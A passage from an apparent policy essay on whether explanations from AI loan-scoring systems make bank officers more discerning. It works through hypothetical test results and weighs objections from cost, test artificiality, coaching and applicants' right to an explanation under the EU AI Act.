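Suppose the group with explanations gets 90% of the comprehension questions right but recognises only 30% of the questions that the explanation cannot answer. It accepts 81% of right advice and 57% of wrong advice, compared with 72% and 48% in the other group. The gap between the two rates is 24 points in both groups, so the explanation made officers more willing to agree but no better at telling good advice from bad. A comprehension test alone would not have revealed this. Under Article 14, an inspector could fairly ask the supplier to state the explanation's limits and try again.

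With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong recommendations in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the two gaps is about 6 points, and somewhat more because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. A test of this size can detect a large effect but not a small one, and some tasks leave explanations little room to help. It would therefore be unfair to fail a supplier whose explanation does not measurably improve discernment. A more reasonable standard is that officers should understand the explanation, recognise most of what it leaves out, and not become less discerning. The regulator would still have to choose the pass marks, and should look at the two acceptance rates separately because rejecting a good applicant and accepting a bad loan harm different people.

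The test could also cover unfairness, by comparing how often officers wrongly refuse newcomers with how often they wrongly refuse other applicants. This may require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. The amended AI Act allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow listed safeguards, but it does not require them to check for bias.

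A third group of officers could use a readable scorecard that is as accurate as the opaque system. If they were clearly more discerning than both other groups, that would be good evidence for step 3 of the usual argument, at least for loans. If they did no better than officers who saw only scores and error rates, the goal of informed decisions would give little support to a law requiring readable models for loan decisions.

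### The case against such tests

The obvious objection to compulsory experiments is their cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, already considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the amendment only postponed them. Experiments would add to those demands. A large supplier could afford the test above, which would take about an hour from each of 200 officers, but a small bank could not run it at all. With ten officers in each group, the margin of error would be almost 19 points, so the result would mean very little.

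Testing is much less of a burden if the supplier runs the test once for all its customers and repeats it only after a significant change in design. Articles 13 and 14 already put the duty on the supplier. The law could also require tests only for systems where a mistake does serious harm. Rules without tests are a burden too, since every bank would pay for explanations and every officer would spend time reading them, even if the explanations had no effect or made people more gullible.

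A more serious worry is that the tasks are artificial. Officers who know that an inspector is watching will be more careful than in their normal work. They may also notice that the system is wrong half the time and become suspicious, whereas a real system might be wrong in 8.5% of cases, and people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. An explanation could therefore help officers catch mistakes in the test but not in the bank's daily work. But waiting for mistakes to occur naturally would take a very long time, because at a rate of 8.5% each group would need nearly 12,000 files to produce 1,000 wrong recommendations.

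Airports partly solve this by projecting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice. A bank could similarly mix old files containing planted errors into the normal queue, provided that the officers know this happens from time to time and no real applicant waits longer or gets a wrong decision because of it. The results would be more realistic, though planted errors would probably still be easier to spot than ones nobody has thought of.

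Suppliers could also coach officers for the test, for instance by training them to answer "cannot tell" whenever they are unsure. The regulator can make this less effective by including questions that the explanation does answer, and by keeping the questions secret and changing them. It is fine if a supplier then improves its results by making officers more careful about what an explanation shows.

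A deeper objection is that applicants have a right to an explanation even if the officer decides just as well without one. Courts hear defendants even though a hearing often doesn't change the outcome. Letting a bank stop explaining its refusals once an experiment found that explanations didn't affect decisions would treat the applicant's right as only a way to improve the officer's work.

This is a good argument against using discernment to decide whether applicants get explanations. It doesn't apply to Articles 13 and 14 or the FDA's criterion, because these exist to help users decide or supervise, and it is fair to ask whether they do. Tests are also useful where the right to an explanation belongs to the affected person. According to the CJEU, people should be able to understand an automated decision well enough to contest it, so a regulator could give refused applicants the bank's explanation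 and ask them which of their data the bank used and what they would challenge. A bad result should lead to a better explanation and never be a reason to stop explaining.

Even a good result would not settle a complaint from someone like CK. If 95% of applicants understand the bank's letter, the other 5% still have the same right as everyone else. The bank would have to explain the decision to them in another way, for example through a member of staff who can look at the file and answer questions.
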